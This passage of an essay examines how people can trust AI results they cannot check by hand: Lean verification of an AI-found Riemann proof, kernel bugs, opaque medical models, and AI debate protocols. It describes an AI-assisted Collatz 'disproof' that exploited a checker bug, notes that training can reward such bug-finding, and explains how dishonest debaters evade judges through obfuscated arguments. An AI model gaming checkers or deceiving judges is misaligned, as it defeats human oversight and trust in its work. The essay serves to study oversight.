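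Code can compile and still prove something other than what it appears to prove. An AI could have given a familiar name to a different object somewhere in 17 million lines. The Lean community checked for this by writing a separate file that stated the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared that statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proved, and both reported an exact match.

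An AI could also have slipped in an extra axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can prove the Riemann hypothesis in one line by adding it as an axiom. Sutherland had Lean list the axioms the theorem depended on, and there were only three, all standard.

The checkers had to understand only one short statement and three axioms. Software could check the rest, so nobody had to read the 17 million lines.

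### Whether the checker is right

The software can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Refuting it would have been a major result. Both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda had accepted the proof.

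The proof was wrong. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel mishandled one complicated kind of definition. Some of the definition's inputs disappeared before the kernel checked them, so it could miss an input of the wrong type. Someone who exploited this bug could prove a contradiction, and in ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction. The Lean team released a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the problem.

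Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, which its developer had already fixed. Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version that still had the bug. The proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the part that Lean's kernel never checked. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Lawrence Paulson, who has spent decades working on other proof assistants, was pessimistic about second checkers. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura's account, two days later, partly answers him. OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. OpenAI was looking for these bugs, so Paulson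 may still be right about proofs that people submit in good faith. But AI-written proofs need a tougher standard, because training that rewards an AI for getting proofs accepted also rewards it for finding bugs, whether or not anyone intends that.

By October, Lean came with a stronger safeguard. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel formally proven never to accept a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel itself. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so the developers made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. The same bug is very unlikely to affect both.

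Under the supervision of a human expert, Claude wrote the checker con-leche and the proof of its consistency. Claude also found the Riemann proof, so anyone who suspects a hidden flaw in its work can instead rely on nanoda, a checker written by people, which also accepts the proof. So do Lean's official kernel and several checkers contributed by other people. As a precaution, the checkers were run on an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run malicious code.

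Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. Alpöge and Claude had worked on it for months, while Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads, and con-leche checked it in just over three minutes. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

### What happened to the written argument

A kernel checks only the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that this check may provide no evidence about whether an accompanying prose proof is correct. Their main example is OpenAI's 2026 result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI published a written argument as well as Lean code, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs don't correspond.

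This needn't cast doubt on the theorem, because a valid formal proof of the right statement is enough. But anyone who studies the written version to find out why the theorem is true may be learning an argument that nobody has checked, which is much like being given an unfaithful explanation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers all possible texts, so we can't infer from it how often AI translates a typical paper badly.

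A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released the code, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in the draft within hours. Mathematicians could not rely on it as they could on the proof that nobody had read.

They still want an explanation and have started working on one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, tracks the progress. Within five days, a group at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Six kernels accepted the shorter version. Rubinstein has also used several AI models to write a guide in the style of a normal mathematics paper. Its second draft has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it fully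 proves. So the original was hard to read partly because it was badly presented, and people may well come to understand the proof. They already have excellent reason to believe the hypothesis, though whether they *know* it is true is a question for philosophers.

### Whether checking is easier in general

In a short 2022 post, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that people who have studied P and NP tend to think checking an answer is easier than finding one because NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. What they learned about those problems may not hold for others, so it doesn't show that people can supervise AI systems much more capable than themselves.

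Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can do this, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can work out, for every possible program, whether it stops, so no method can check every answer to this task.

The example is correct, and it refutes the claim that checking is *always* easier. One reply is that an overseer doesn't have to judge every program. They can ask for a program with a proof that it stops, and reject any program without one. Such a proof is easy to write for the "hello" program. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the overseer keeps soundness but gives up some completeness, because they will also reject good programs that nobody can prove will stop. The Riemann proof suggests that the results an overseer can still accept could be very valuable, and could include some far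 beyond what people can explain.

Another reply, which I don't think works, is that the counterexample is irrelevant because nobody needs superhuman AI for tasks as easy as writing a program that stops, and the tasks that matter are hard. Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet shows the problem with this reply. Finding a diet that adds ten years to people's lives is hard, but inventing one that sounds as if it might is easy. The difficulty of finding a real one doesn't help an overseer who can't tell the two apart.

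So Wentworth's objection refutes the general principle but not particular checks. Freivalds' test works because of a fact about matrices, and Lean works because of facts about logic. For any other task, someone has to show that a bad answer would probably fail the check, even if the system that produced it was trying to pass.

### Results that have no such check

For many of the things people most want AI to do, nobody has shown that. Zhang and colleagues exclude creative work, contested judgements and people's preferences from their framework, because there is no agreed truth to check them against. They also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every possible input. This is awkward for AI safety, because "this system will never help anyone build a weapon" is a claim of that kind.

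People can check only parts of a plan. Suppose an AI proposes flood barriers for a coastal city. Engineers can check that the costs add up, that the barriers would withstand a given wave, and that the construction schedule has no conflicts. But the plan also relies on guesses about how high the sea will rise, whether future governments will pay for repairs, and what people will do during a flood warning. A superhuman planner might make these guesses better than anybody, but the city wouldn't find out whether they were right for fifty years, when it would be too late to choose another plan.

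The city also has to decide what it wants the barriers to protect. If there is only enough money to protect either the old town or a larger, poorer district, residents can check the AI's figures for both and still disagree about which to protect. They have no ground truth to compare the AI's recommendation with, only arguments that they find more or less persuasive.

Science falls somewhere in between. A laboratory can measure a protein's shape and compare it with AlphaFold's prediction without knowing how AlphaFold made it. A program can confirm that an equation follows from a theory's assumptions. But a general law covers cases that nobody has measured, and a formula can fit all the available data and still include a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Experiments can rule out many wrong theories, but they take time and money.

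Formal proof can't close the gap, because people still have to check that the statement being proved is the right one. An AI could prove in Lean that its flood plan is "safe" under some definition of safety and some model of the sea and the city. The proof would be as certain as the one for the Riemann hypothesis, but people would have to judge for themselves whether the definition left anything out, as the misstated Fermat theorem left out the word "positive". A mathematician can spot that omission in seconds, but residents might not notice an omission in the definition of safety until the city flooded.

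## Whether reliability can replace reasons

If a person knows that a source is nearly always right about a certain kind of question, do they also need the source's reasons to know the answer or to act on it? Philosophers called reliabilists hold that a true belief can count as knowledge if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't defend it. Others hold that people who know something must have grounds they could examine for themselves.

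Acting on a conclusion may have different requirements from knowing that it is true. A patient can sensibly take a drug that nobody fully understands, but a prisoner may deserve to hear the reasons for a parole decision even if the decision was correct.

### A proof too long to read

In mathematics, the dispute began with the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer's help. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, describe the proof as an argument by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, the smallest of them would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. But for any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements, there is a smaller map that also needs five, so the smallest one can't exist.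 A computer had to check the arrangements because the calculations would take a person more than a lifetime.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that this proof had changed mathematics. His argument was roughly this:

1. A traditional proof convinces mathematicians, is surveyable (a person can go through it and check it), and could be turned into a formal proof.
2. The four-colour proof has the first and third features, but nobody can survey it.
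3. Mathematicians therefore accept it partly because they trust the computer.
4. That trust depends on evidence about machines and programs, much as trust in a telescope depends on evidence about telescopes.
5. So people know the theorem partly from experience, and mathematics now includes experiments.

Tymoczko did not doubt that mathematicians knew the theorem. He denied that they knew it a priori, meaning by reasoning alone.

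Secco and Pereira complain that he used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. A patient reader can check every step of a proof without being able to take it in at a glance.

Proofs that people can survey are not always safer. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-color theorem in 1879 with only a few cases, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. Secco and Pereira repeat Appel's story that, at an early talk on the computer proof, listeners over 40 couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under 40 couldn't believe that 700 pages of hand calculation were. The philosophers Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied to Tymoczko that calculation is partly empirical whether a person or a computer does it, so the computer had not introduced anything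 new.

### Trusting a computer as one trusts one's memory

Tyler Burge gave a different reply in 1998, and Duede and Davey defend it in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. A mathematician halfway through a proof might wonder whether she has already proved some minor result, remember that she has, and carry on without testing her memory. Her conclusion depends on the reasoning she remembers, and "my memory is reliable" is not one of its premises. She might be misremembering, but she is entitled to rely on her memory unless she has a reason to doubt it. Reading a thermometer is different because it adds information that reasoning alone could not supply.

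Duede and Davey think that Appel and Haken's program was more like memory than like a thermometer. It did what Appel and Haken would have done by hand, only faster, and they could in principle have said at any moment which case it was working on and how.

Suppose a neural network had learned from examples to recognise maps that need only four colours, had made no mistakes in testing, and then approved every case in the proof of the four colour theorem. Mathematicians would have strong evidence for the theorem but not a priori knowledge of it, because they would be relying on the network's track record and nobody could say how it had reasoned. Duede and Davey argue that such a system can still lead to a priori knowledge if it writes out a formal proof and a transparent program checks it. If mathematicians verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis this way, then on this view they would know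 it in much the same way as they know older theorems.

This is convincing as long as nobody has a reason to doubt the checker. But mathematicians got a reason when Lean's kernel accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Someone who discovers that her memory has failed her needs evidence before she relies on it again, and mathematicians need the same for a kernel. The repairs and the independent checkers provide that evidence, but it is evidence about software, which is what Tymoczko said mathematicians were relying on. So Burge seems right about checkers that nobody has a reason to doubt, and Tymoczko about what people need once they have one. Their disagreement makes little difference to the four-colour theorem, since both thought that people knew it.

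### Relying on other people

Long before AI, experts relied on results they hadn't checked. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it, if they have good reasons to think someone else has it. He added that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs, because life is too short to investigate everything.

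His main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years making and improving equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then went through 2.5 million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in the paper.

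Hardwig left readers to choose between two conclusions. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding the claim, or the team knows it but none of its members does.

Neither conclusion quite fits a proof that nobody has read. Hardwig insisted that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics experiment, somebody understood each part, but for the Riemann hypothesis, the chain ended with software. This is easier to accept because each step of a formal proof follows simple rules, so a trained person can inspect any step, though never all of them.

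A formal proof also removes one of the best reasons for distrusting an expert. Hardwig thought that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or dishonest. AI companies have an interest in announcing proofs of famous theorems, but their motives don't affect whether the steps in a proof are valid.

### What mathematicians want from a proof

Many mathematicians were still unhappy with the AI proofs of 2026. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) point out that proofs have historically been intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians could understand their ideas and pass them on. They think a proof needs these qualities to justify belief. A mathematician who doubts a theorem can check an intelligible proof instead of taking someone's word for it.

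The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a similar view in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority and says he doesn't *know* a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. One of his examples of real conviction is that a straight line crosses a circle at most twice. Anyone who tries to picture a third crossing soon becomes convinced it's impossible.

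Friedman's standard is very demanding. Hardwig observed that most footnotes are appeals to authority, so by this standard most researchers don't know much of what their own work depends on.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, is less concerned with the definition of knowledge than with what mathematicians are trying to achieve. He starts with the goal of solving as many problems as possible, then keeps adding what it leaves out until he has five stages:

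1. Somebody finds a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. Somebody explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the textbooks, restated in its natural generality and with the right proof instead of the first one.

AI has sped up the first two stages, so Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can explain and absorb them. He considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable. Many applications become feasible only after a theory has reached that stage, and AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had organised in this way.

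Tao also worries that AI explanations will be too smooth. Authors who struggled with a step usually leave signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show readers where to slow down. If AI removes the signs, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, covered with the frustrated notes he wrote on it when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. But Tao is one exceptional reader, and others may have given up. The problem seems fixable, because people could ask an AI to mark the difficult steps, although the steps that are difficult for an AI might not be the ones that are difficult for people.

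Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if software has verified it.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, opposes any use of AI in mathematics and thinks that Tao concedes too much. Weinreich holds that a paper certifies that its author has fully understood a piece of mathematics, and that working through a machine's proof cannot replace the understanding that comes from writing one's own.

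### Whether it is true and what people learned

Much of this disagreement disappears if we separate whether a theorem is true from what people learned from its proof. In 1999, Yehuda Rav imagined a computer that could instantly label any mathematical statement true or false. Enayat (2026) uses this machine in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* to show how much a bare answer leaves out, much as Deutsch used his oracle for experiments. Proofs contain methods, constructions and links to other problems. Mathematicians often look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true, because a second proof may remove an unnecessary assumption or connect two fields.

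So the Lean community could, without contradiction, have full confidence in the Riemann hypothesis while its proof was incomplete under Tao's rule. The distinction also helps reconcile Duede's two positions. Duede can hold that an unreadable proof gives people knowledge and still find it an empty triumph because it gives them little else.

Even a result that people can check by hand may teach them little. In the summer of 2026, the AI model Fable refuted the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when functions built from polynomials can be reversed. Its counterexample is easy to verify by hand, so mathematicians didn't have to trust a computer. But Weinreich notes that it's much harder to see where the counterexample came from. Tao wrote a blog post to explain it, and disclosed that he had used AI for that too.

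Even with this distinction, Friedman still disagrees with Duede and Davey about whether running a checker means examining the evidence or taking somebody's word. The distinction also doesn't settle what to publish. If a formal proof showed that a widely used code was easy to break, banks would need to know at once, whether or not anyone could explain the proof. Tao's list of useful new projects includes a registry of formal proofs, which might be a good place for results that still need an explanation.

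### Drugs that nobody understood

In most uses of AI, the answer doesn't come with a proof. When a model predicts that a patient will recover safely at home, the doctor may have only the model's track record to judge the prediction by.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, point out an odd consequence of a common view. If more accurate AI systems are harder to explain, and people need an explanation to judge whether to trust a system, then making a system more accurate makes it harder to trust, even though accuracy should count in its favour.

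The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long put results before explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium stabilises people's moods. Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. In the 1980s, they gave many heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these can kill. A large trial then found that patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

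London's argument is strong for systems that have been through something like a drug trial, but it gives little support to a model that its makers have tested only on old records. Even a long track record can leave risks undetected. Decades of experience with aspirin in adults did not reveal its link to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Doctors noticed the link only around 1980.

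Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a general theory of this kind, called computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They argue that people can be justified in believing a computer's results without being able to follow what it does, as long as they have evidence that it is reliable. That evidence can come from testing the software, checking that its results hold up under different assumptions, its history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. In a 2021 paper on medicine, Durán and Karin Jongsma added that a justified belief is not enough to justify a doctor's actions. A model might correctly predict that a treatment will add three months to a patient's life, but the patient may not want the treatment.

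### The pneumonia model

A case described by Rich Caruana and colleagues shows how a track record can mislead. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat low-risk patients without admitting them. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another model produced readable rules, and one rule recommended sending patients with asthma home, even though the doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

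The rule fitted the records because the hospital's policy was to send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which worked so well that they rarely developed severe complications. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of these patients would have complications at home but only 5% do in intensive care, while 10% of other patients have them in either place. The records would then show asthma patients with half the complication rate of other patients.

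If P(A | B) means the chance of A given B, the model had learned

P(complications | asthma and the hospital's usual care)

but the decision to send someone home depends on

P(complications | asthma and treatment at home)

and the records had little to say about that. Testing the model on more of the hospital's patients wouldn't have helped, because those with asthma had also received intensive care. The model would have kept scoring well until somebody acted on it.

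A randomised trial might have caught the mistake. Suppose 1,000 patients go where the model recommends, another 1,000 go where doctors would normally send them, and 80 in each group have asthma. At the percentages above, 16 of the asthma patients in the model's group have complications, compared with 4 in the other group. But each group also has 92 complications among the remaining patients, so the totals are 108 and 96. Chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The researchers would probably notice the harm only if they looked at asthma patients separately. They might well do so, because asthma is a known danger, but by then 12 more people would have had severe complications.

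Because the rule was readable, people could spot the problem before the model hurt anyone, and without any new data. But they spotted it only because they already knew about asthma. If the misleading pattern had involved something doctors knew nothing about, they might have mistaken it for a discovery.

Caruana and colleagues were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. Someone could have tested this by changing the asthma entry in some records and rerunning a network, but only if they had already thought to check asthma.

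### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she writes that using such models often doesn't reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age or diagnosis.

One of her examples is a rule for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 facts. With that many facts, a typing mistake could keep somebody in prison without anyone noticing. A defendant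 could check the facts used by the short rule in a minute. People could also object to the rule itself, for example because it treats young men more harshly than young women.

Rudin's case is weaker for tasks such as recognising images. She told Nautilus that interpretations there are "completely within the eye of the beholder". Readable models are also sometimes less accurate. Nautilus describes an insurance company that chose one even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. The company was risking its own money, but a hospital that made the same choice would be accepting more mistakes about its patients, and would need to show that readability prevented at least as much harm as those mistakes caused.

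### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics expect more of machines than of people. A loan officer may form an opinion within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then sincerely give a more respectable reason. Judges give reasons too, but these don't record what went on in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but think such explanations should resemble the ones people give each other instead of describing the model's inner workings.

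Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, people are wrong to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore people are wrong to worry about this.

There is good evidence that people often don't know why they decided something, which supports the first premise. The second premise is weaker, because if officials and machines are both opaque, we might demand more of both.

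Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations justify holding algorithms to a higher standard than people. Scale is one plausible reason. Someone who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another bank, but if every bank uses the same model, it will turn the same people down everywhere. But machines are easier to test. A bank can run an application through a model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, whereas a loan officer would remember the first application.

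Better accuracy would not answer every complaint. *What we owe to decision-subjects* argues that decision-makers owe proper consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes violate this duty. Suppose a parole board follows a model that is right 90% of the time, and nobody knows whether the model took account of a course a prisoner completed. Raising its accuracy to 95% would make a mistake less likely, but the prisoner still couldn't tell whether anyone had considered the course.

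### When a track record is enough

These cases suggest that people can act on a reliable source without its reasons when four conditions hold:

- New cases resemble the ones in the track record, and will go on doing so once people act on the source's answers.
- Somebody has measured how often the source makes the mistakes that matter, including for groups that might differ from the average.
- People will notice mistakes in time to correct them.
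- Nobody affected by the decision has a right to the reasons.

A program that recommends films easily meets all four conditions. The pneumonia model fails at least the first three. Following its advice would have ended the intensive care that made asthma look safe. The team had measured its errors only while asthma patients were receiving that care, and if a patient sent home had died, the mistake could not have been undone.

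The first condition is especially hard to confirm. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used software to design a circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. The software rearranged the components thousands of times until the circuit worked almost perfectly. According to Nautilus, the design used fewer parts than any engineer would have. Some of them weren't connected to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. These parts affected the others through slight electromagnetic interference, which engineers usually guard against because it is unpredictable. The circuit stopped working when Thompson copied the design onto other components, or even when he changed the temperature.

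The circuit's measured error was close to zero, and its failure was harmless and easy to notice. But people who knew only its track record would have had no reason to suspect that the temperature of the room mattered. They could have found out by testing the circuit at different temperatures, if they had thought to. An engineer who had designed an ordinary circuit would have known what it depended on and could have stated a safe temperature range. Anyone who relies on a track record therefore still needs some idea of what the success depends on, which is a small part of an explanation.

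## The case for debate between AI systems

People who rely on an AI system much more capable than they are may not know what could make it fail, but a second system of equal ability might. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge, so that each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

### How a debate works

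The game goes like this:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and picks the system that said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game "zero-sum".

Training then favours whatever wins. The two systems can be copies of one network, as when AlphaZero played chess against itself. After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate. The zero-sum reward is meant to keep the systems opposed. If the rules rewarded both of them for seeming honest, they could back up each other's lies.

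Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of what there is to know about Alaska or Bali, because each system disputes only the other's last statement. A system that switches its answer to Hawaii loses. The debate ends when one system predicts that no reply it could make would change the judge's mind. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because a judge who had forgotten about passports would have felt sure too early.

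Debate doesn't limit how a system finds its answer. The answer could come from a network that nobody understands, as long as the system can defend the answer against a rival.

The proposal assumes that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a system does best by giving the right answer and defending it well, but otherwise training will make systems better at lying. Irving and colleagues treat this assumption as something to test separately for each kind of question.

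### A false total for 1,024 numbers

The premise is clearly true in some cases. Suppose a judge has to decide what 1,024 numbers add up to, but has time for only a few sums. The first system gives the total as 51,300, but the true total is 51,200.

The rules require the first system to give a subtotal for each half of the list. Two true subtotals would add up to the true total, so at least one of them must be false. The opponent names a half with a false subtotal, the first system splits that half in two, and so on:

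| Splits so far | Numbers left | First system's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 51,300 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 26,300 | 26,200 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,900 | 12,800 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,710 | 1,610 |
| 9 | 2 | 203 | 103 |
| 10 | 1 | 147 | 47 |

After ten splits, the first system has to claim that a particular number on the list is 147. The judge looks it up, finds 47, and gives the win to the opponent. The judge has done ten small additions, to check that each pair of subtotals added up to the total above it, and has looked up one number. A list of a million numbers would take 20 splits.

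If the first system had told the truth, it could have given true subtotals at every step, and the opponent would have had no error to point out. So the first system's best strategy is to give the right total at the start.

### What a judge can decide

Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time. If one system may submit a single written argument x about a question q, the judge can settle the questions for which the answer is "yes" exactly when

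∃x: H(q, x) = 1

where ∃ means "there is" and H = 1 means that the judge accepts. These are the problems in NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the condition becomes

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

where ∀ means "for every". Now the argument has to survive every possible reply. This already helps the delivery company that had no easy way to show that its route was the shortest. If it isn't, an opponent can win by showing a shorter one.

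Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. The paper's main theorem is that debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE if the number of statements can grow as a fixed power of the question's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Two perfect players can debate this by playing the game, and the judge only has to check that the moves are legal and count the score, even if the judge could never have chosen those moves. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

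Go suits debate well because it is already a contest between two players, but *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems come in that form.

The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any question a debate can decide can be decided by a debate in which the number of places the judge looks at grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. Doubling the size of the question therefore adds only a fixed amount of human work, as with the list of numbers.

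But "optimal play" assumes that both systems find the best possible statement every time, no matter how much computing that takes, that training leads them to do so, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ, and the judge only has to test one number at the end. But at least one system has to know the right count first, and the fastest method they cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 100 that is about a thousand trillion steps, which a large computer could manage. For n = 300 it is far beyond any computer, and neither system could tell which half of the range had the wrong count. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

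### Flaws that nobody can find

In the example of the sum, the opponent could find the false half by adding up the numbers. Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* that a liar can often prevent the opponent from finding the false part of an argument.

Researchers had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and changed the rules whenever the dishonest side found a trick. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, their remedy was to save a copy of the system when it made the statement and let the opponent question that copy, which doesn't know where the debate went next. But they found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are false because of a few bad steps and so long that neither side can find them.

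A simple example uses a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no fast method of finding its factors is publicly known. The liar claims that the number *is* prime, and splits the claim in two:

- It has no factor below X.
- It has no factor from X upwards.

The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If there are 2^1,000 candidate factors, narrowing them down to one takes 1,000 splits, and an opponent who guesses at every split will almost certainly miss a factor. The liar doesn't need to locate the flaw and can't locate it either.

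A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, since testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than factoring it. In physics, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. The dishonest debaters built theirs by choosing a claim that sounded relevant, that would help their case if true, and that they didn't themselves know to be true or false. They then supported that claim in the same way. Honest arguments also grew long. Barnes and Christiano show one that had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final points.

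In both cases, the judge sees a long argument in which nearly every step checks out, and an opponent who insists there is a mistake somewhere. A judge who sides with the argument gives up soundness, because they will accept obfuscated lies. Siding with the opponent gives up completeness, because the judge will then reject long honest arguments.

This removes most of what the PSPACE theorem seemed to offer. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have realistic computing power, people can trust only their answers to problems in a class called MA. MA is like NP, except that the judge may use random checks, as in Freivalds' test, and accept a small chance of error. By this measure, debate can't establish much more than one system could with a written argument.

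### Writing out the whole argument

One response is to make sure the opponent can always find the flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the first system to write out its complete argument. The opponent reads all of it and points to one bad step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

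One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI has to leave out studies with clear flaws, which takes judgement. Suppose it excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of people would agree the study is clearly flawed. If the opposing AI objects, human raters judge only that study. The first AI wins if close to three-quarters of them agree that the study is clearly flawed. Otherwise, its opponent wins.

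This works only if small errors in predicting people don't add up. The theorem assumes that if every prediction is off by at most some small amount, the chance of reaching a given conclusion changes by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements then grows with K². K could be small for a review that combines many studies, but it could be as large as T for an argument of T steps in which every step matters, and then the method would save nothing.

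The number of human judgements stays constant, but it can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The constants were presumably chosen to make the proof simple, and a practical version would need far fewer judgements.

The more serious restriction is that people must be able to check the whole written argument, given enough time. The method saves them from reading all of it, but doesn't help when no such argument exists. The whole argument must also be written out, whereas in the 1,024-number debate the first system wrote out only the parts that the opponent questioned.

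### Putting probabilities on the claims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) still split claims into parts but change which system has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim.

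Suppose the prover's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither system knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that one of the ten must be false, which is enough to reject the conclusion. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

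On average, the prover gains nothing from a flaw it can't locate. The theorem extends this to dishonest provers in general. It shows that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than a dishonest prover can, on average, avoid losing to it. How much more it may need depends on the number of subclaims at each step, because the bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each subclaim, so ten subclaims multiply the bound by about a billion.

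The price is that the estimator can also defeat some true arguments by doubting many subclaims slightly. An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, which means that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

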